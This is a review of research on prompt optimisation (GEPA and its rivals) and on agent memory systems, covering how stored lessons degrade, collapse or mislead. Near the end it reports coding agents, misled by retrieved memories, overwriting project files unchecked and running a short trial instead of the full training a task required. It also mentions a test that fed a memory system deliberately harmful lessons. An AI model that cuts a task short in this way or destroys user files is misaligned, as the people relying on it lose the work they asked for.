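Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of 12 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 12 fail, every advantage is zero, so the algorithm learns nothing from the rewards, even if the error messages were informative.

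Agrawal and colleagues trained on four tasks per step with 12 attempts at each, or 48 rollouts. Over 500 steps, this came to 24,000 rollouts.

### Results on Qwen3 8B

The table shows test scores for the six tasks. HoVer requires finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. In PUPA, the system gets help from an outside model while revealing as little as possible of the user's private information. AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math are maths tests.

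| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merging | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
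| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 52.40 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, though its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than one question. GRPO did better on AIME, where it got nine more answers right out of 150 (30 problems, each answered five times).

HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than 90% of GEPA's net lead over GRPO. Both tasks involve searching Wikipedia, and GEPA received written feedback naming the missing articles, while GRPO learned only from a score. GEPA's advantage may therefore depend heavily on how much information the evaluator's feedback contains.

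### What "35 times fewer rollouts" counts

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. The figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's search then continued to 3,593 rollouts, because nobody could have known at rollout 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. GRPO also finished below the starting score on IFBench, so the ratio compares a small gain with no gain. Over the full budgets, GEPA used between 3.4 times fewer rollouts than GRPO (on HoVer) and 13 times fewer (on the two maths tests).

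Agrawal and colleagues also measured how many rollouts GEPA needed to match GRPO's best validation score. The number ranged from 243 to 1,179, depending on the task. This is a better measure of efficiency because it compares the two methods at the same level of performance.

GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. On HotpotQA, testing a rewritten prompt takes six rollouts, three with the old prompt and three with the new one. Validating a rewrite that passes this test takes another 300, so the budget of 6,871 rollouts allows for about 21 validated rewrites. GEPA reached its best result after 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback tasks, but that count leaves out the validation rollouts, whose scores determine which candidates the search rewrites and which one it returns.

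Both methods used more computation than their rollout counts show. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts were all for training and don't include the validation runs it made every 20 steps, while GEPA's total leaves out its calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison with GRPO covers only one small model. GRPO requires access to a model's weights, so Agrawal and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights OpenAI doesn't release.

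In the main experiment, GRPO trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the fixed Qwen model, which takes less computing power than training all the weights. When the researchers trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA's lead was similar, so the adapter probably doesn't explain the result on that task. They didn't repeat the check on the other five tasks. The fixed budget of 24,000 rollouts may also matter. Some reinforcement learning projects use hundreds of thousands, and GRPO might have kept improving with more.

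*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix up what behaviour a method can produce, how efficiently it searches, and how much information its feedback contains. GEPA's advantage over GRPO could come from its richer feedback, its search procedure, or both. Running GEPA with only scores as feedback would help separate these two effects.

Some skills may be hard to put into a prompt. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) describes using GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B at tic-tac-toe. The model's rating rose but stayed well below one of the study's reference players, and its play became repetitive. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6. The study concludes that closing the skill gap would require changing the weights.

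### TextGrad, Trace and prompts from another model

The researchers compared GEPA with other prompt optimisers on GPT-4.1 Mini, using similar rollout budgets for all of them. Trace, like TextGrad, uses written feedback to improve the parts of a system, and MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and solved examples.

| Method | Average over six tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 53.03 | – |
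| Trace | 56.30 | 3.27 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.67 | 5.64 |
| TextGrad | 59.14 | 6.11 |
| GEPA | 65.22 | 12.19 |
| GEPA with merging | 66.36 | 13.33 |
| GEPA, using prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B | 62.03 | 9.00 |

TextGrad almost matched GEPA on LiveBench-Math (63.84 against 64.13), but on AIME it lowered the score from 49.33 to 46.67 while GEPA raised it to 59.33. The researchers ran both TextGrad and Trace in the Trace software, which couldn't give each prompt its own feedback as GEPA does, so part of GEPA's lead may come from better-targeted feedback.

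The last row shows that prompts optimised for one model can help another. The researchers used the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9 points, more than with any rival optimiser run directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. About half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38.00 to 65.67. The HotpotQA prompts may have transferred so well because advice about what to search for next is useful to any model in the same system.

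*Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports less success with GEPA on science and maths questions. Prompts optimised with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.4 mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%, but hand-written prompts did better for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both of the study's tests.

### Merging two candidates

GEPA has an optional merging step, which combines two candidates that descend from the same ancestor and have improvements to different prompts. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 1.14 points but lowered Qwen3 8B's by 2.45, mostly because Qwen3 8B's IFBench score fell to almost 9 points below that of the starting prompts. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that merging was poorly timed for Qwen3 8B, since they had used the same settings for both models.

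Zhao and colleagues tried nine versions of merging, pairing each of three rules for when to merge with each of three rules for combining conflicting prompts. They tested each version on five sets of tasks with both models. In all ten combinations of task set and model, at least one version beat GEPA without merging. This is weaker evidence for merging than it seems, because the best of nine runs would beat a tenth run 90% of the time even if merging made no difference. No version was best in every combination, and the best versions changed when they reran the experiment with different random seeds.

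Their results also suggest that the fall on IFBench may have little to do with merging. For each model, the correlation between validation and test scores on IFBench across ten runs was almost exactly zero, so a high validation score didn't identify a good prompt. One likely reason is that the IFBench test uses kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training and validation tasks.

### Luck in choosing prompts

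A rewrite has to do better on only three tasks to reach validation. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 rewrites that had passed this test in runs of GEPA and several variants. On the full validation set, only 233 beat the prompt they came from, while 171 were worse and 54 were equal. The small test saves rollouts by discarding some bad rewrites, but passing it is weak evidence that a rewrite is an improvement.

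AdaGEPA tries to improve the rewrites by replacing one of the three feedback tasks with a task chosen to expose a known weakness. It found good prompts earlier than GEPA on several benchmarks, though its final advantage was less reliable. On a dialogue task, it led by 2.5 points on validation in the first five pairs of runs, but the two methods finished level in a replication with ten pairs.

Luck also affects scores on the full validation set. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the improvement to expect from luck alone:

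expected lucky gain ≈ (σ ÷ √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

Here *n* is the number of validation tasks, *k* is the number of candidates, and σ measures how much the difference between two prompts varies from task to task. In one of their HotpotQA runs, with 100 tasks, nine candidates and σ = 0.181, the formula gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points on validation and scored slightly below the starting prompt on the test. In a maths run, the formula gives 3.4 points, and the validation gain of 6.0 points carried over to the test. The formula treats the candidates as independent, which they aren't, so it only roughly estimates the gain to expect from luck.

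Adjusting the search to the same validation set less often may reduce the problem. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a version of GEPA that makes several rewrites at once before updating its pool. With the same number of rollouts, the best settings scored 72.1% on the LiveBench-Math test, compared with 68.9% for standard GEPA, and 60.0% on HoVer, compared with 49.0%. These settings were selected by their test scores, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated. In a separate comparison on LiveBench-Math, standard GEPA scored nine points lower on the test than on validation, while a version making eight rewrites at a time scored only two points lower.

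Validation also makes GEPA impractical below a certain budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, allowed each optimiser only 250 rollouts. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs, because validation can use up that budget before the search finds a better prompt. Their own method, which uses one small set of tasks for both feedback and selection, returned it unchanged in 13% of runs. Across seven benchmarks, their method averaged 63.5%, compared with 59.9% for GEPA.

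### Room for improvement on reasoning models

Recent models need less instruction than Qwen3 8B, so a better prompt may have less to add. Giummarra and colleagues call the available improvement headroom:

headroom = best score that any prompt could achieve − starting score

Nobody can measure the first term directly, because a better prompt might always exist. But if neither an optimiser nor a person can improve on a one-line prompt, the headroom is probably small.

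They tested this in October 2026 on two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions. The tests used 500 HotpotQA questions, scored by overlap with the correct answer, and 250 competition problems from MATH-500.

| Test and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
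| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, GEPA made no significant difference for DeepSeek and returned the original prompt for Qwen. The hand-written prompt made both models worse. On MATH-500, GEPA's gains of 5.6 and 7.6 points were both statistically significant. Each result comes from a single optimisation run.

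The starting scores were similar on both tests, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that there is little room for improvement. The type of mistake also matters. The researchers checked the 18 maths problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. In 12 of them, the original attempt hit the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. In the other six, the original answer was correct but in a format the scoring program didn't accept. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final answer and explained the expected format. The researchers found no case where the prompt had corrected faulty mathematics, and a higher token limit might have recovered some of the missing answers without any optimisation. They didn't report the same check for Qwen.

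The HotpotQA result looks very different from GEPA's 20-point gain in the original paper, but the task was also different. In this study, the models received ten paragraphs, including the two they needed. The original paper's Qwen3 8B system had to find the articles itself, which left much more to explain in the prompt.

*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested GEPA on two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with each model rewriting its own prompts. GEPA beat the starting prompt in only five of ten comparisons, which covered both models on five tests. On HotpotQA, where the models received three retrieved passages, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 51.0% and Llama's from 32.3% to 41.0%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen's score fell from 25.2% to 21.1% and Llama's from 9.3% to 7.3%. Both models had plenty of room to improve on those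 tasks, but GEPA found no instructions that helped.

GEPA may also do better when the tasks resemble one another. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA barely changed scores on a mixture of reasoning problems but did well on IFBench. The paper attributes the difference to the variety of the reasoning problems, which makes their feedback less consistent about how to improve a shared prompt.

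## Stored lessons that get worse as they are rewritten

An agent with a written memory keeps revising its notes as it works, sometimes hundreds of times, and each revision starts from the previous version. A GEPA search, by contrast, ends with a finished prompt, and Reflexion's notes build up over only a few attempts at one task. In a longer-lasting memory, a mistake or omission in one update can affect every later task.

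### Dynamic Cheatsheet

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe a memory that a model rewrites after every question. If *m*ₜ is the text of the notes when question *x*ₜ arrives, then

answer *y*ₜ = Model(*x*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = Curator(*m*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

The curator is the same model with a different prompt. It can add a strategy or a piece of code, and correct or delete old notes. It never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether a solution is worth keeping. A second version of the system looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, then updates the notes before answering.

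On the Game of 24 number puzzles, GPT-4o solved 10% with a plain prompt and 99% with the second version. Early in the series, it wrote a Python program to try every combination, then saved the program in its notes and reused it for later puzzles. With the same detailed instructions but empty notes, it solved only 19%, so the notes account for most of the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

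On competition maths, the instructions account for more of the gain. Claude solved 23.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with a plain prompt, 36.7% with the instructions and empty notes, and 50.0% with the first version of the system, so the notes added four problems. Pasting similar earlier questions and answers into the prompt, without any notes, gave 43.3%. On a set of 133 AIME problems, pasting in examples gave 39.1% and the better version of the notes gave 40.6%, a difference of two problems.

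Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that models are better at reading long texts than at writing them out again. When rewriting the notes, the curator sometimes replaced old ones with a placeholder such as "Previous content [...] preserved". The old notes were then lost, because only the new text is supplied with the next question.

### Context collapse

The loss can be sudden. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated apps, for example to split a bill among roommates. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. The researchers call this context collapse.

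The ACE system avoids rewriting its whole memory. It stores a list of separate entries, each containing one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every entry has an identification number and counts of how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one model call works out what went right or wrong, and another writes any new entries. Ordinary software then adds these entries, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates. Since no model has to reproduce the old entries, a poor summary can't erase them.

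The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3.1. The AppWorld column averages four completion rates. FiNER requires labelling the figures in financial reports, and Formula requires financial calculations. In the first four rows, any learning happened on separate training tasks. In the last two, the system updated its notes as it worked through the test.

| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
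| No learning | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, with correct answers | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, without them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet during the test, without answers | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE during the test, without answers | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The paper's headline comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld uses a higher score for ACE, 59.5, from a run in which ACE started with notes it had already written from the training tasks. When ACE started without notes, it led by about 4 points.

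Keeping separate entries accounted for most of ACE's gain. On the easier of AppWorld's two test sets, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks without learning and 76.2% with ACE. It completed only 67.3% when the model had to rewrite the whole text at each update.

Keeping lessons as separate entries doesn't protect against bad ones. On AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code runs, which gives it outside feedback even without the correct answers. FiNER, which involves labelling financial figures, provides no such signal, and both systems made the model worse at it when they learned during the test without answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also had a model write deliberately harmful lessons. ACE's FiNER score fell to 66.7% when this happened at every update, but was still 76.1%, well above the score without learning, when it happened at every fifth update.

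### One consolidation or many

A memory can also get worse gradually. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied consolidation, in which a model rewrites the records of many attempts into shorter general lessons. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, lessons updated repeatedly as new records arrived scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons that a model had written in one pass from the same records.

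Their best-known experiment uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers generated the puzzles themselves, so they knew the rule behind each one. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then went through these puzzles ten times, seeing a correct solution to each puzzle every time and updating its lessons after each one. When it tried the 19 puzzles again, it solved only ten with the resulting lessons, compared with 18 when it used lessons from a single pass over all 19 solutions.

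The paper is inconsistent about this result. According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the puzzles, but according to the main text, its accuracy falls to 54%. Ten out of 19 is 52.6%, so the main text is right and the failure rate is a little under half.

The fall from 100% also overstates the damage, because the researchers selected puzzles the model had already solved. A puzzle that a model solves 60% of the time can enter such a set after one success, and the model still has a 40% chance of failing it on the next attempt even if nothing has changed. Some of the nine failures would probably have occurred without any memory.

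To get a fairer estimate, the researchers ran the whole experiment ten times on the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% ± 5.4 | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% ± 4.9 | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% ± 5.3 | 20 of 33 |

Accuracy fell by 20 points over ten rounds, less than half the loss the original experiment suggests but still far more than the variation between runs. Average accuracy hardly changed after one round, but the first round of lessons seems to have made some puzzles much easier and others almost impossible. Eleven puzzles were never solved again, while the other 22 were now solved about 83% of the time on average. Luck can't explain the eleven, since a puzzle with a 50% chance of success would fail ten times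 in a row only about once in a thousand. By the tenth round, the model's success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had fallen to about 64%.

The gap between one pass and repeated updates was also smaller across ten runs on the original 19 puzzles. Lessons from a single pass averaged 70.0%, and lessons from repeated updates averaged 55.8%. Both methods were tested on the same selected puzzles, so the selection effect doesn't explain this difference.

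### Decline over longer streams

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns records of past tasks into reusable procedures, on the simulated online shop WebShop. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.64 out of 1 with procedures from eight examples. Its score fell to 0.20, the same as with no memory, when the procedures came from 128 examples. One procedure contributed to the drop by leading the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying anything. Deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

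A good starting memory didn't prevent the decline. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes from 768 successful attempts, and with these notes Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks, compared with 19 without notes. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, then rewrote the notes 200 times, adding lessons from six more records each time, and Qwen's score fell to 22. In a similar run, a single update merged 50 notes into one and cut the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960. The score dropped from 37 to 24 after that update, much like the context collapse on AppWorld.

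Stronger models also had trouble when they managed their own notes. In another test on the grid puzzles, four recent models worked inside a coding agent that let them freely inspect, revise and delete notes. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No notes | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
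| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates both the rise to that score and the fall from it. GPT-5.5's rise, for example, was a single puzzle. The 22-point falls for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to luck. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer puzzles than they had without notes, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more. Long use of a memory therefore erased most of the early gains but didn't always leave the model worse than when it started.

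The researchers tested seven published memory systems, and all of them fell from their best scores. This included ACE, even though it keeps its entries separate. On AppWorld, ACE finished 50 points below its best score with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5.

Context length doesn't seem to be the cause. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

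### How lessons go wrong

Zhang, Lin and colleagues read the stored lessons and identified three ways in which consolidation spoils them.

The model may group the wrong experiences together. The grid puzzles came from six families, each with its own way of choosing which shapes to change. In one family, the solver keeps only the shapes inside a frame. After an update, the lesson for this family included a step for comparing the shapes inside with those outside and marking any matches. That step mixed elements of two other families, and no puzzle in the set required it. Grouping the records by type before consolidating them produced better lessons, and mixing types within an update made the lessons get worse faster.

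A lesson can also lose the conditions that limit its use. In the ALFWorld run, 21 of the 38 notes that remained after 200 rewrites opened with almost the same instruction, to always light up the target object with the desk lamp. Only eight of the 48 test tasks involved the lamp. These notes replaced more useful advice, such as that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. In another case, GPT-5 mini started with a lesson about recolouring the largest object and rewrote it 50 times. By the end, the lesson was to find the maximum of some "numeric attribute", with no mention of size.

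The third problem is overfitting, which happens when the records are too similar. When the model saw only one family of puzzles over and over, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described surface features of the examples instead of the underlying method.

A faulty lesson can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's memory held only one lesson, which was to find the frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. The model then received a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every shape of one colour. It wrote a short program that passed all ten tests when it worked without the memory, but with the memory it treated the coloured shape as a frame, followed the lesson and passed none.

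The researchers also used GEPA to find a better prompt for a model with damaged lessons. Average accuracy recovered from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt included instructions to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint. Much of the recovery may therefore have come from the model relying less on its memory.

### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the causes, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on new puzzles from the same six families after 400 updates.

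| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons that the model can rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it can only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it can add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Lessons that it can only add to, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but the figures support this only weakly. Banning rewriting alone added 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation between runs. Hiding the old lessons from the model added another 20 points, which suggests that faulty lessons were influencing the new ones. Letting the model delete lessons also helped.

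Hiding the old lessons from the model isn't a practical solution, because the model then can't check whether a new lesson repeats an old one. When each update covered eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons no longer improved accuracy, and the list eventually grew too long for the context window.

Updating less often is more practical. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, accuracy did not decline between 100 puzzles (56.2%) and 400 puzzles (59.0%). A larger batch lets the model see more examples of each type before it generalises.

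### Keeping the records

The simplest alternative to consolidation is to keep a record of each attempt and put those records in the context. Each record summarizes one attempt, so it is shorter than the full transcript but doesn't combine attempts. The table compares this method with four ways of writing lessons. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, and "ACE+" means ACE with access to correct answers.

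| Test and model | No memory | All records | ACE+ | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5 mini | 14 | 23 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
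| ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

Keeping all the records gave the best score in five of the seven rows, even though 54 of the 140 AppWorld records came from failed attempts. ACE with correct answers came out ahead by three tasks out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld. It also beat having no memory in four other rows, most clearly for GPT-5.4 mini on ALFWorld. But it lowered the AppWorld scores of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so correct answers don't guarantee useful lessons.

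These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding about full histories. When Suzgun and colleagues put every earlier AIME question and answer into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7%, 10 points less than with empty notes. Most of those earlier answers were wrong, and nothing in the history indicated which. Records that include the outcome, or feedback from the software, give the model a better chance of telling good examples from bad. The later study also used newer models.

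When the agent could store both records and lessons, the records alone gave almost all of the benefit of the combined memory in tests on the grid puzzles. The lessons alone did no better than no memory.

Records can't accumulate forever, because they take up more of the context with every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that a long-running agent will eventually need to generalise. They recommend keeping the original records as evidence and consolidating them only when there is good reason to, instead of after every task.

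### When the notes are missing

Even a well-kept memory helps only while its text is in the context, but training can make the gain last without it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on tasks in which it answered, received criticism from a larger model and tried again. One method adjusted the weights so that the model would give the improved answer straight away, and another trained it to predict the criticism. The researchers then tested the model on a single attempt with no criticism. On logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 80.2% with the first method and 88.0% with the second, compared with 37.3% for training on scores alone. A method that used feedback to improve text without changing the weights scored 5.5%. Putting criticism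 in the context during training wasn't enough by itself, since ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts reached only 35.2%. In maths, the advantage over training on scores alone was much smaller, at 2 to 8 percentage points on the MATH500 test.

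## Whether lessons carry over to other tasks and other models

Most of the agents described so far used their notes on the same kind of task the notes came from. Lessons would be more useful if they also helped with other kinds of task, or if a new model could use an older model's notes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Memory Transfer Learning*, using agents that write code.

### Four ways to record a task

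The agents worked on six benchmarks: programming contest problems (LiveCodeBench), exercises in several programming languages (Aider Polyglot), bugs in real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2), replicating astrophysics papers (ReplicationBench) and machine-learning research (MLGym-Bench). A model attempted every task, judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and turned the attempts into four kinds of memory:

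- A full record contains every command the agent ran and the computer's response, but not the agent's reasoning.
- A workflow gives a goal and the few commands that matter for reaching it.
- A summary describes the task and explains in a paragraph what the agent did and why it worked or failed.
- An insight is a piece of general advice with a title and a short description. The model had instructions to leave out specific files and details.

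When testing an agent on one benchmark, the researchers removed every memory that came from that benchmark. An agent fixing bugs in real projects could therefore use lessons from contest problems or astrophysics, but none from other bug fixes. The software represented each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly captures its topic. It added to the agent's instructions the three memories whose embeddings were closest to that of the new task.

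### Gains from other kinds of task

The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5 mini solved at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark | No memory | Full record | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Aider Polyglot | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
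| ReplicationBench | 11.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 18.9 |
| MLGym-Bench | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Average | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

Insights raised the average from 0.523 to 0.560, or 18 more tasks solved out of 491. Seven of the 18 were on ReplicationBench. Full records helped on four benchmarks but hurt on two, with four fewer tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2 and one fewer on MLGym-Bench, which has only 12 tasks.

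More general formats had higher averages, but neighbouring formats differed by only two to seven tasks. The gain from insights was also smaller when each attempt counted separately, with success rising from 43.5% to 45.4%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder improved by 2.6 and 1.8 points over three attempts, so the improvement isn't specific to one model.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of generality among insights in the same format. They had a model guess the original task from each insight, then compared the 30% of insights that revealed the most about the task with the 30% that revealed the least. The less revealing insights did slightly better on three benchmarks, scoring 53.4% versus 52.3%.

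### Working habits

To find out what had carried over, the researchers took the tasks that the agent solved only when it had insights and used GPT-5 to classify how the memory had helped. Algorithmic strategy, such as a suitable formula or data structure, accounted for 5.5% of the gains. Most of the rest came from working habits: inspecting code before editing it, making small changes, writing a quick test and following the required output format.

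In one case, the agent failed without memory to fix a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. It succeeded when given advice, drawn from a contest problem, to check a fix with short tests. But it also edited a different file the second time, and the advice doesn't obviously explain that choice. Some tasks in the collection would probably have succeeded on another try anyway, so the classification is a better guide to what the lessons contained than to what caused each success.

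*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) found a similar effect outside programming. GPT-5.5 handled requests that required it to find and use several software tools. The researchers took lessons from a simulated office worker, whose requests were mostly about email and news, and gave them to an agent serving someone interested mainly in games and music, and vice versa. Average accuracy was 72.0% without memory, 75.0% with the other user's lessons and 78.0% with lessons from the user's own tasks, so about half of the benefit carried over immediately. When the agent started with the other user's lessons but kept updating them, accuracy reached 78.5%.

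### Passing memories between models

Kim and colleagues also gave each model insights that another model had written. The table shows average success per attempt on three benchmarks.

| Model doing the tasks | No memory | Another model's insights | Its own insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (from DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (from Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (from GPT-5 mini) | 51.1% |
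| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (from GPT-5 mini) | 41.3% |

Borrowed insights raised the average in all four cases, but by at most 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek's insights lowered GPT-5 mini's score on two of the three benchmarks. The results are stronger evidence that borrowed insights do little harm than that they help. A model's own insights did better than borrowed ones in three cases and equally well in the fourth.

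### How a successful lesson can do harm

Some memories made the coding agents fail tasks they could otherwise solve. In a C++ exercise, an agent retrieved a workflow for writing a file in R. It copied the pattern and overwrote the project's files without checking their structure. General advice can also mislead agents. An insight recommended checking that data and model files exist before a long experiment, and an agent used it to justify a short trial run instead of the full training the task required.

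The agent did worse when a model chose the three most useful memories from 20 candidates, or rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the task, than when the agent was given the three closest matches. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need.

The most extreme failure comes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory systems on 23 of its tasks. Agents without memory solved the group of tasks that require finding a living thing, but agents using Hermes, an open-source system that stores concrete procedures, scored −100 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and −80 with V4 Pro. Hermes had retrieved steps for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed them exactly.

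Across all 23 tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 and 55.8 with the two models, compared with 75.7 and 80.6 without memory. The other six memory systems all did better than no memory, so adding memory doesn't necessarily lower scores.

Zhu, Li and colleagues' own system links procedures with opposite goals. For example, when it retrieves instructions for heating something, it can also show the instructions for cooling, with a warning not to confuse the two. With V4 Pro, these warnings raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7, but added only 1.8 points on a set of web tasks, which contain few such opposites. The only pairs on the system's list of opposites are heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither describes finding a living thing, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings would have prevented Hermes's failure.

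A procedure that matches the goal exactly can also stop working when the software changes. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents full records of ten successful attempts before each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The records came from a version of the test in which some commands were worded differently.

| Model | No retrieved records | Old records | Old records with commands updated |
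|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.4% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
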